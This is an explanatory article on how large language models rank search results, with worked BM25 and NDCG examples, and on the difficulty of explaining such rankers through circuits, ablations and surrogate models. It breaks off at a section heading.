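# Explaining and simplifying the ranking functions learned by large language models

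## How language models rank documents

A ranking function takes a search query and a document and returns a number for how relevant the document is to the query. Sorting documents by that number gives the list of results. For decades, people wrote these functions by hand, basing them mostly on counts of matching words. Large language models now order documents better on most tests. These models are neural networks with billions of learned numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell what ranking function a model has learned by reading its parameters. Explaining such a ranker means describing what it computes in terms a person can check, and simplifying it means finding something smaller that orders documents in nearly the same way.

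### The two-stage pipeline

A large language model is too slow to run over every document in a big collection, so search systems use two stages. A fast retriever searches the whole collection and returns a short list of candidates, then a ranker, or reranker, puts them in a better order. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source package for running such rankers. By default, the package uses the word-matching formula BM25 to retrieve the top 100 documents for each query. The reranked list often goes to a chatbot, which answers from the few passages at the top.

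A ranker can only reorder the documents it receives. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) compared 31 ranking systems on 35 test sets in November 2026. On two of those sets, both built around mathematical theorems, BM25's top 100 results included a relevant document for only 18 to 20% of the queries, so the choice of ranker made no difference for the rest.

### BM25, worked by hand

BM25 is the usual first stage, and it is also a good example of a ranking function that a person can follow completely. For a query Q with terms q₁, q₂ and so on, and a document D, the score is

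$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f(q, D) is the term frequency (TF), the number of times the term occurs in the document. |D| is the document's length in words and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for rare terms. If n of the N documents in the collection contain the term, a common version is

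$$\text{IDF}=\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

That leaves two free parameters, k₁ and b. The first sets how quickly the effect of repetition levels off. However often a term occurs, the fraction never exceeds k₁ + 1. The 2008 textbook section *Okapi BM25* explains that at k₁ = 0 only the presence or absence of a term matters, while a large k₁ comes close to using the raw count. The parameter b sets the correction for length, from none at b = 0 to full scaling at b = 1.

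Take a collection of 1,000 documents with an average length of ten words, and the query "flea cycle". Suppose 10 documents contain "flea" and 100 contain "cycle". The IDF values are then ln(990.5/10.5) = 4.55 and ln(900.5/100.5) = 2.19. Let k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the defaults in Pyserini, a standard toolkit for search experiments. The two documents are:

- A: "The life cycle of the flea has four distinct stages" (ten words)
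- B: "Flea collars, flea combs, flea powder" (six words)

Document A contains each term once and has exactly average length, so both fractions are 1.9/1.9 = 1 and the score is 4.55 + 2.19 = 6.74. Document B contains "flea" three times and "cycle" not at all. Its length correction is 1 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the fraction is 5.7/(3 + 0.9 × 0.84) = 1.52. Multiplying this by 4.55 gives a score of 6.90, using unrounded factors.

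So BM25 ranks the shopping list above the answer. The reason is easy to find by changing a parameter and recomputing the scores. With b = 0, document B loses its bonus for being short, and its score drops to 6.65, just below A's. With k₁ = 0, repeated terms no longer raise the score, and B's drops to 4.55. No comparable explanation exists for a ranker with seven billion parameters.

### Measuring an order with NDCG@10

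To compare rankers, researchers need queries for which human assessors have graded documents, for example from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). The standard measure on such data is NDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the top ten results. It divides the grade at each rank i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the ten values, and divides the sum by what the best possible order would have earned:

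$$\text{NDCG@10}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal order}}$$

Suppose a query has three relevant documents, with grades 3, 2 and 1, and a ranker puts the grade-2 document first, the grade-3 document third and the grade-1 document seventh. The divisors at those ranks are 1, 2 and 3, so the sum is 2 + 1.5 + 0.33 = 3.83. The ideal order gives 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. NDCG@10 is therefore 3.83/4.76, or 0.805. Swapping the documents at ranks one and three would raise it to 0.910. The ideal order includes relevant documents that the retriever missed, so even a perfect ranker can score well below 1. Many papers report NDCG multiplied by 100.

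Most of the results below come from the TREC Deep Learning tests of 2019 and 2020 (DL19 and DL20), which use a collection of web passages called MS MARCO. DL19 has only 43 judged queries and DL20 has 54, so small differences in scores mean little.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current neural rankers are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers of identical design. The 13-billion-parameter version has vectors of 5,120 numbers and 40 layers. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input are its activations.

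Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens in view and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's vector. Two of the matrices a head uses are called "query" and "key", but this "query" is unrelated to the search query. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

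The parameter count follows almost entirely from these dimensions. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers*, use the approximation

$$N \approx 2\,d_{\text{model}}\,n_{\text{layer}}\,(2\,d_{\text{attn}}+d_{\text{ff}})$$

where the d's are the widths of the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP's inner layer. With the conventional inner layer of four times the model width, 32 layers of width 4,096 come to 6.4 billion parameters and 40 layers of width 5,120 to 12.6 billion. Two thirds of that sits in the MLPs. Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, give the same share, and it is one reason they look for ranking features there.

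The direction of attention differs between model families, and this matters for ranking. In BERT, Google's 2018 model, a token receives information from the tokens on both sides of it. In Llama and most other large language models, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

### From a language model to an order

RankLLaMA makes direct use of that last token. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval*, built it from Llama 2. The input is the word "query:", the query, the word "document:", the document, and a marker for the end of the text. After the final layer, a linear layer turns the marker's vector into a single number by multiplying each entry by a learned weight and adding up the results. That number is the relevance score. In training, each query comes with one relevant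 passage and 15 irrelevant ones that the retriever had ranked highly. With s⁺ for the relevant passage's score, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}}$$

which falls as the relevant passage pulls ahead of the others. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so a score of 4, say, has no fixed meaning outside the list it belongs to.

RankLLaMA is a pointwise ranker, meaning that it scores each document independently of the others. It is also a cross-encoder, meaning that it processes the query and document together. An ordinary language model can do pointwise ranking without a new layer. The model is asked whether the document is relevant to the query, and the score is the probability of "yes" as the next token, usually divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The earlier ranker monoT5 worked in much the same way with "true" and "false", according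 to the survey *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025).

A pairwise ranker takes a query and two documents and outputs which document is more relevant. Comparing every pair of 100 candidates in both orders takes 9,900 runs of the model. A sorting algorithm such as heapsort makes only the comparisons needed to determine the order, roughly 240.

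A listwise ranker receives many labeled documents at once and writes out the labels in order of relevance. Long lists do not fit into one prompt, so rankers usually use a sliding window. For 100 candidates, with windows of 20 documents and steps of 10, the model first orders candidates 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and continues up to 1 to 20. A highly relevant document near the bottom can move up through successive windows to the front, and nine runs are enough to bring the best ten there. Some recent listwise models write out a chain of reasoning before ranking, while others write nothing and take relevance from the model's attention weights, as *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) describes.

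Peng and colleagues ran these designs on Flan-T5-XL, without training it for ranking, and used the same 100 BM25 candidates per query for each design. Compute is measured in petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations).

| Method | Model runs per query | Compute per query | NDCG@10 on DL19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 0 | – | 0.506 |
| Pointwise, probability of "yes" | 100 | 0.036 | 0.650 |
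| Pairwise, all pairs | 9,900 | 6.826 | 0.713 |
| Pairwise, heapsort | 242 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
| Listwise, written order | 245 | 0.282 | 0.569 |
| Listwise, label probabilities | 245 | 0.216 | 0.689 |

Comparing documents with heapsort scores 0.055 higher here than asking the yes/no question, but takes about seven times the compute. The weak result from having the model write out an order is probably due more to this model than to the design, since the larger Flan-T5-XXL reaches 0.662 the same way. Training also matters. The fine-tuned RankLLaMA is pointwise and scores higher than anything in the table, although it starts from better candidates.

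A pointwise score depends only on the query and one document, so it is a fixed function of two texts, as BM25 is once the collection is fixed. A listwise result also depends on which other candidates are present and on their order. Gruber shuffled the candidates on SciFact, a test set of scientific claims, for models that received the whole list as one multiple-choice question. Perplexity Decider v1.2 lost 0.130 NDCG@10, another model fell from 0.525 to 0.180, and Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. An explanation of a listwise ranker would have to cover how it responds to position as well as content.

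### LoRA fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of one task. Updating all seven billion parameters takes a great deal of memory, so Ma and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

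$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Chowdhury and colleagues used rank 32 when they turned two further language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, into rankers. At that rank, adapting a square matrix of width 4,096 means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/64 as many. After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as before. LoRA gives a compact description of what changed when a language model became a ranker, but the ranker is no smaller, because it still uses all of the original weights.

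### What size buys

BM25 has two free parameters. MiniLM, a small transformer that many search systems use as a cross-encoder, has 22.7 million parameters in its six-layer version and about 33 million in its twelve-layer version. RankLLaMA has 7 or 13 billion.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare the two ends of that range. On DL19, BM25 has an NDCG@10 of 50.6, RankLLaMA 7B 75.6 and RankLLaMA 13B 76.0. On DL20 the figures are 48.0, 77.4 and 77.9. The ranker accounts for only part of the 25-point gap on DL19. Ma and colleagues, who reported the original results, had RankLLaMA reorder the top 200 passages from RepLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter retriever whose own order already scores 74.3 on DL19. The 7B ranker adds 1.3 points there and 5.3 on DL20. They also report that monoBERT, a 110-million-parameter cross-encoder that reorders BM25's candidates, scores 72.3 on DL19. The larger RankLLaMA does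 no better on BEIR, a collection of test sets from other fields, where the 7B model averages 56.6 and the 13B model 56.5.

Gruber's figures give a cleaner comparison because every system reorders the same BM25 candidates. The third benchmark, BRIGHT, consists of queries whose answers take reasoning to recognise.

| Ranker | Parameters | TREC DL | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 2 | 0.493 | 0.438 | 0.137 |
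| MiniLM-L6 | 22.7 million | 0.701 | 0.471 | 0.121 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 568 million | 0.702 | 0.493 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 Reranker 8B | 8.19 billion | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.204 |

On TREC DL, the smallest network does as well as one 360 times its size, but it was trained on MS MARCO, the source of the TREC DL passages. On other datasets the larger model ranks better, and on BRIGHT the small one makes the initial ordering worse. The models also differ in training data, so parameter count is only part of the explanation. These results give some reason to hope that a much simpler ranker could work on ordinary web queries, but much less reason to expect it to work on other material.

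Model size matters most when the model has not been trained to rank. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) reports results from listwise prompting of Google's Gemma 3 models on vague, half-remembered descriptions of things people were trying to find. The BM25 order had an NDCG of 0.389 over the top 1,000 results. The 27-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.553, the 4-billion-parameter model left it roughly unchanged, and the 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 0.176. Training on the task can make up for much of the difference in size. In *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026), a 109-million-parameter cross-encoder fine-tuned on medical procedures beat a 4-billion-parameter ranker with an optimised prompt by 2.6 points of NDCG@3.

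### Rankers in use in 2026

Cross-encoders remain the standard where precision matters, and rankers built on large language models are the newer branch, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). Gruber describes a market of small open cross-encoders such as MiniLM, open rankers of about 8 billion parameters, and commercial services from companies such as Cohere and Voyage AI. Some open listwise rankers learned from orderings produced by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Decision models, available since September 2026, return a probability for each possible answer to a question instead of writing text. The best of them work as pointwise rankers when asked whether each passage is relevant, and they match the best commercial services. Perplexity Decider v1.2 averages 0.540 across six families of test sets, and so do Cohere's Rerank 4 Pro and Voyage's Rerank 3. A thousand queries cost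 $1.27 with the Perplexity model, $2.84 with Voyage's and $5.05 with Cohere's.

Perplexity publishes the 26.1 billion parameters of its ranking model, so anyone with the hardware can record its activations. Cohere and Voyage AI don't publish their rankers' parameters or even say how many there are, so outsiders can study only the inputs and outputs of those models.

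## What a full explanation would require, and why size stands in the way

BM25's formula completely explains its mistake with the flea query. The formula gives the exact score for any query and document (fidelity), its parts are the ones that actually produce the score (causal truth), nothing outside it contributes (coverage), and a person can work through it with a calculator (human size). An explanation of a neural ranker can have some of these properties without the others. It can predict the ranker's scores well but be wrong about how the ranker computes them, or be right about every part but far too long to read. So it helps to judge the four properties separately.

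### Fidelity

An account has fidelity if someone can use it to predict what the ranker will do with new queries and documents. That can mean predicting the scores or only the order. For scores, the usual measure is R². With sᵢ for the ranker's score on document i, ŝᵢ for the predicted score and s̄ for the ranker's average score,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

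A perfect account has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has 0. Pearson correlation is more forgiving. It measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line, and ignores differences in scale. For order, a common measure is Kendall's tau. Count the pairs of documents that the account and the ranker put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). For n documents without ties,

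$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman correlation also measures order, and is simply Pearson correlation computed on rank positions.

Suppose a ranker gives five documents the scores 9.0, 8.8, 8.6, 1.0 and 0.5. Account X predicts 8.6, 8.8, 9.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Its R² is 0.996, but it reverses the top three documents, which puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order and lowers tau to 0.4. Account Y predicts 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1. It orders all five documents correctly, so its tau is 1, but its Pearson correlation with the ranker's scores is 0.48. Y is the better guide to the order of a results page, while X is better for a system that discards every document scoring below 5.

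Pooling many queries can also inflate a correlation. If a ranker gives higher scores on some queries than on others, an explanation that predicts only the average score for each query may have a good R² but be unable to order the candidates for any query. Computing tau within each query avoids this.

None of these measures uses human relevance labels, so they do not show how accurate a ranking is against those labels. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used quantities from inside the twelve-layer MiniLM to build linear formulas that imitate it. On 12 test sets from BEIR, they compared these formulas with BM25 and with formulas fitted to random inputs. The candidates were BM25's top ten documents for each query.

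| Method | Pearson with MiniLM (median) | Spearman with MiniLM (median) | NDCG@10 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM itself | 1 | 1 | 0.510 |
| Linear formulas | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Random inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.350 |

BM25 agrees with the human assessors slightly better than MiniLM does, but it describes MiniLM poorly. The linear formulas describe MiniLM much better, though they agree with the assessors less than either BM25 or MiniLM does. NDCG is an especially weak measure of how well a formula describes MiniLM here, because there are only ten candidates to reorder and even the random inputs reach 69% of MiniLM's NDCG.

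The formulas leave about 29% of the variation in scores unexplained, since a Pearson correlation of 0.84 squares to 0.71. They also reproduce the ranking order unevenly, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons. A linear formula cannot capture everything a nonlinear network does, they did not examine the MLPs, and MiniLM may use world knowledge it learned in pretraining.

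World knowledge is probably the hardest of these to put into a formula. For the query "who founded the maker of the iPhone", a passage saying that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple in 1976 is a good answer only to a reader who knows that Apple makes the iPhone, and neither text contains that fact. To predict the ranker's score, an explanation has to include the fact, or at least some way to find out whether the ranker has learned it. BM25 also depends on a long table, the IDF of every term, but anyone can rebuild that table by counting documents, while there is no such procedure for the facts stored in a language model's billions of parameters.

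A good result on a test set is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish local faithfulness, which covers a finite set of known inputs, from global faithfulness, which covers every possible input. Simplified accounts that match a network locally but fail elsewhere are common, and are known as "interpretability illusions". Testing an account on new queries from the same source catches some of them, but testing it on a different kind of query catches more.

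### Causal truth

An explanation can predict a ranker's scores well and still be wrong about their cause. If longer documents in a collection tend to contain more of the query's words, document length will predict the scores of a ranker that doesn't use length. Because correlation alone can't show which features a ranker uses, researchers intervene on its components and measure the change in its output. They ablate a component by removing it or replacing its output with an average, or patch it by copying in its activation from a run on another input.

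Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, define the necessity of a set of components S as

$$\text{Necessity}(S)=1-\frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

where M is some measure of performance, averaged over test inputs. They pair it with specificity, the effect of S on the behaviour in question as a share of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Without such a check, a component that a ranker needs in order to process English at all would pass for a ranking component.

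The necessity ratio makes sense only if M is zero when none of the ranking behavior remains. A raw relevance score does not meet this condition. When Lu and colleagues ablated 13 of MiniLM's attention heads, the average score on one set of documents fell from 5.15 to −4.39, which would make the heads 185% necessary. Kendall's tau between the ablated ranker's order and the original order is a better choice because it is 1 for the intact ranker and about 0 for a random order.

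Patching also requires a suitable second input, which is hard to find when studying relevance. In many language tasks, researchers change only a single name or number. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, point out that changing a few words rarely makes a relevant document irrelevant. In their study of Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the whole document with an irrelevant one and cut both to the same length. The two inputs then differ in wording and subject as well as relevance, and a patch can carry over any of these differences.

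There is a further difficulty with the components themselves. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A small example has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\;0),\qquad f_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad f_3=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

We can test for a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry in the feature's direction and adding the results. If only one feature is present, its test gives 1 and the tests for the other two give −0.5, and a simple nonlinear function can set the negative values to zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three features, as long as the features rarely occur together.

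Ablating the first neuron by setting it to zero removes feature f₁ and lowers the readings for f₂ and f₃ from 1 to 0.75. If the ranker's scores change, the neuron matters, but any of the three features could be the reason. The problem is worse in a ranker built from a large language model, because it still contains most of what the model learned before it became a ranker. A neuron that helps to detect matching words may also respond to French verbs or recipes.

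Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake, in which an important component looks useless. In the standard example, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Some of its attention heads do little until researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name, and then these backup heads supply it instead. A similar result in other models is called the hydra effect.

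In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of redundancy in GPT-2. They cut three connections between components in different combinations. The model's accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they cut any one connection, but fell to about 31% when they cut any two. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have dismissed all three as unimportant.

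### The cost of testing combinations

Redundancy means that researchers have to test components together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Consider only attention heads, and only pairs in different layers, because a head can pass information only to later layers. With L layers of h heads each, the number of pairs is

$$h^2\cdot\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

The table applies this to the twelve-layer MiniLM and to Llama-3.1-8B, and extends it to groups of three heads in three different layers. It assumes one patched run for each combination and prompt.

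| | MiniLM | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads per layer | 12 × 12 | 32 × 32 |
| Heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Pairs | 9,504 | 507,904 |
| Groups of three | 380,160 | 162,529,280 |
| Runs for all pairs, 100 prompts | 950,400 | 51 million |
| Runs for all groups of three, 100 prompts | 38 million | 16.3 billion |

Llama has seven times as many heads as MiniLM but 53 times as many pairs. It also has about 240 times as many parameters, so each run takes far more computation. At 20 runs a second, one machine would need a month to test Llama's pairs and about 26 years to test its groups of three. A well-funded laboratory could afford to test the pairs, but these estimates leave out the MLPs and treat each head as a single unit across all token positions. Path patching, which Lu and colleagues used to test whether one component sends information to another, takes two patched runs per pair,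 which doubles the number of runs.

In practice researchers test far less. Liu and colleagues used only 100 queries from each dataset to limit the computation, even though they patched components separately rather than in every combination. Lu and colleagues started at MiniLM's output and worked backwards, following only the heads with the largest effects. When they reached the 13 heads that match query words with document words, they had time to trace the inputs of only three. This kind of search is sensible, but it can miss components that matter only in combination.

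Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts, that has at most a given number of neurons and produces the same output as the whole network on one input. Every known algorithm that solves all cases of this problem becomes impractically slow as the network grows. The problem is still hard for shallow networks, and many related problems are hard even to solve approximately. The proofs are for multilayer perceptrons and concern the worst case, so a particular ranker may be easier.

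They also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, even if other neurons are superfluous. Such a circuit must exist whenever the whole network works and an empty one doesn't, because removing neurons one at a time must at some point turn a working circuit into one that fails.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a ranker's behaviour that the named parts account for. To measure it, researchers reverse the ablation: they keep the named set S and replace everything else. Barez and colleagues call the result sufficiency:

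$$\text{Sufficiency}(S)=\frac{M(\text{only } S \text{ active})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

The whole network always has a sufficiency of 1, so a sufficiency score means little unless the size of S is also given. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. The parts of the network outside the circuit may handle unusual inputs, which are often what someone investigating a ranker cares about.

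The formal criteria can also give odd results. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that, under the definitions from the original study of indirect object identification, removing parts can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. A circuit that counts as faithful, complete and minimal can even contain a smaller circuit that also counts as all three.

A bigger problem is that very different circuits can do the same job. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could complete the name sentences with every other connection set to zero. They searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Both sets completed every sentence correctly. They had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and shared 96. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

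After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The penalty was not the main reason for this small overlap, since 20 searches run without it from different random starting points had 20 connections in common, out of 6,560. The same pattern appeared in grammar tests and in a task about completing Python documentation.

In Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation, the connections' contributions add up in the residual stream, and the output depends on the total. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones produce nearly the same total. The totals don't have to match exactly, because "Mary" only has to score higher than "John". More connections mean many more subsets, so a ranker with billions of parameters should have more of these alternative subsets than GPT-2 does.

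However, fewer different circuits may explain a ranker if each has to reproduce its scores. Chen and colleagues' results with Edge Pruning, a search method that replaces the missing signals with patched activations, suggest this. When the search only required circuits to produce the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When it required them to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. Requiring a circuit to match a ranker's scores on many documents should likewise rule out more candidates than requiring it to pick the same top result. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments used a ranker.

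It is also unclear how much a circuit's performance in isolation reveals about the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe a problem they call context distortion. The components of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model. A sufficiency test replaces those signals with activations from another input, averages or zeros. One circuit can therefore score higher than another simply because the replacements disrupt it less.

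To see how often this leads researchers to the wrong circuit, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task. They scored each circuit's faithfulness in the usual way, by how close its output probabilities come to the intact model's. For most tasks, they also measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the better faithfulness score.

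In runs of four automated search methods on pretrained language models, the score preferred the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs when replacement activations came from other inputs, with rates from 13.2 to 24.4% depending on the method. The overall rate rose to 27.6% when the replacements were averages and 41.2% when they were zeros. Many of the mistakes were small. With activations from other inputs, the circuit that the score wrongly preferred was 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. With zeros, it was 11.75 points worse on average for one method.

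Geng and colleagues then restored some of the intact model's signals around the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, the better circuit then had the better faithfulness score. Some of these reversals are unsurprising, because restoring most of the signals brings any circuit closer to the intact model. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair to find ones that worked, then confirmed those on new prompts.

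Their measure of the better circuit is limited because it also relies on replacement activations from other inputs. Running part of a model always requires putting something in place of the rest, so anyone who claims to have found the circuit behind a ranker should try more than one kind of replacement and repeat the search from several starting points. Results that depend on replacing activations with zeros are the most suspect, including Chen and colleagues' 11 shared connections.

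### Human size

Even a correct and complete account is of little use as an explanation if nobody can hold it in mind. Barez and colleagues propose a direct test. Ask people to predict what a model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and compare how often they are right:

$$\text{Utility}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

For a ranker, a study could ask people to predict which of two documents it will put higher. Most people would often guess correctly without an explanation, because a good ranker usually orders documents as they would. The useful test cases are therefore the exceptions, such as BM25 ranking the list of flea products higher. People relying on common sense would probably get that case wrong, but they could predict it from the formula. Such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that makes sense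 to a specialist in neural networks may mean nothing to a specialist in search.

A circuit can be too big to follow even if it uses only a small share of a model. Geng and colleagues count 963 connections in the circuit that researchers worked out by hand for indirect object identification. The 1,158 connections that Chen and colleagues report are only 3.6% of GPT-2's total. The same share of the 507,904 pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would be about 18,000 connections, and judging relevance is surely more complicated than choosing between two names.

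Some researchers describe models in terms of features instead of heads and neurons. They train an additional network to express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary, and give each direction a short description in words. This reduces some of the confusion from superposition, since each feature gets its own entry. The graphs that connect the features can still be enormous. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have to prune or group them before anyone can understand them, and pruning reduces coverage. Each graph also describes only one input, so explaining how a pointwise ranker scores 100 candidates for a single query would take 100 graphs.

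Even a short formula may not let a person predict a model's score from the text alone. Lu and colleagues' formulas give a simple description of how MiniLM combines the attention weights of 13 heads, but getting those weights for a new document requires running MiniLM. BM25 scores can be computed directly from the text, but their correlation with MiniLM's scores is only 0.46.

### What auditors, engineers and scientists need

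Few people need all four properties in full. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a shopping site's ranker favours the owner's products. The auditor needs fidelity on the relevant kinds of query, an account that a regulator or a court can understand, and causal truth only at the level of the text. Changing the brand name in otherwise identical product descriptions shows whether the name affects the score, even for commercial rankers whose parameters are secret. Showing that the ranker has no such preference is much harder, because it requires coverage. If an account explains 80% of the variation in scores, the preference could be in the other 20%.

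A search engineer who wants a cheaper replacement needs order fidelity, above all near the top of the list, and also score fidelity if the system uses a cutoff. Human size doesn't matter, and a circuit that works on its own is good enough even if twenty others would work equally well. If the engineer cares only about accuracy against human labels, the replacement doesn't have to resemble the original. Causal truth matters when an engineer wants to repair the ranker, for example to stop it from overrating documents that repeat the query, because the engineer has to know which parts cause the problem and what else they do.

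A scientist who wants to know how a ranker computes relevance needs the most demanding kind of explanation. It must have both causal truth and coverage, and fidelity to the scores is more informative than fidelity to the order. Limits on length are less strict, since an explanation that fills a long paper can still be useful to other researchers. The existence of many different circuits is a bigger problem for this goal than for any other. One way around it is to look for what Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit, the parts that every minimal working circuit shares. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this shared set may be very small, and that it depends on how researchers define the task. When they banned the three connections they had identified in GPT-2, their search no longer found good circuits for the name sentences as a whole. When they separated the sentences by the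 order of the names, it found good circuits for each group without those connections. A ranker handles a far more varied mixture of queries, so the parts that seem essential could depend on which queries a researcher groups together.

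## Approximating a ranker from the outside

Anyone who can send queries and documents to a ranker can record its scores and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates them. Fitting a surrogate requires only the ranker's inputs and outputs, so the method works even for commercial rankers. A surrogate can match the ranker's scores closely, and a person can read it if it is simple enough, but it is not guaranteed to show what causes those scores.

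### Fitting and testing a surrogate

To approximate a ranker from the outside, one first chooses features that people understand and can compute without running the ranker. Typical ones are the BM25 score, the share of the query's words that the document contains, the position of the first match and the document's length. (The linear formulas that Lu and colleagues fitted to MiniLM aren't outside approximations, since they use the model's own attention values.) One then runs the ranker on many queries, records its score for every candidate, and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree, that predicts the scores or the order from the features. A small neural network could also imitate the ranker, but people couldn't interpret it.

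The test uses queries that were not used to fit the surrogate. Splitting the data by document isn't enough, because a query could then have candidates in both the training and test data. The surrogate could learn how high the ranker tends to score that query's candidates and predict the test scores from that, without learning how the ranker tells the documents apart. If all the candidates come from BM25, the test also leaves out relevant documents that share no words with the query, because BM25 doesn't retrieve them.

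In a weighted sum, features that describe only the query, such as its length, add the same amount to every candidate's score for that query, so they can raise R² but can't change the order of the candidates.

### Imitating ColBERT with word-matching features

*NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of this method. It fitted surrogates to ColBERTv2, which computes vectors for the query's tokens and the document's tokens separately. For each query token, ColBERTv2 finds the most similar document token, then adds up these similarities to get the score.

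The researchers used 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each, or 48,250 query-passage pairs. They computed 26 features from the texts, including BM25, other scores based on TF and IDF, word and phrase overlap, match positions, and document length. They trained two models to predict ColBERT's scores and a third to predict its ranking of each query's passages, then tested all three on held-out queries.

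A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached an R² of 0.278, and 0.273 with just ten of the features. The model trained on order reached an NDCG@5 of 0.991, with a Kendall's tau of 0.38 and a Spearman correlation of 0.44. Sukherman and colleagues conclude that classical features preserve ColBERT's rankings almost perfectly but explain less than a third of the variation in its scores, a difference they call the score–rank gap.

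A tau of 0.38 is hard to reconcile with "almost perfectly", because it means the surrogate orders 69% of pairs the same way as ColBERT, where guessing would get 50%. The claim therefore depends on the NDCG.

### What an NDCG of 0.99 means with five candidates

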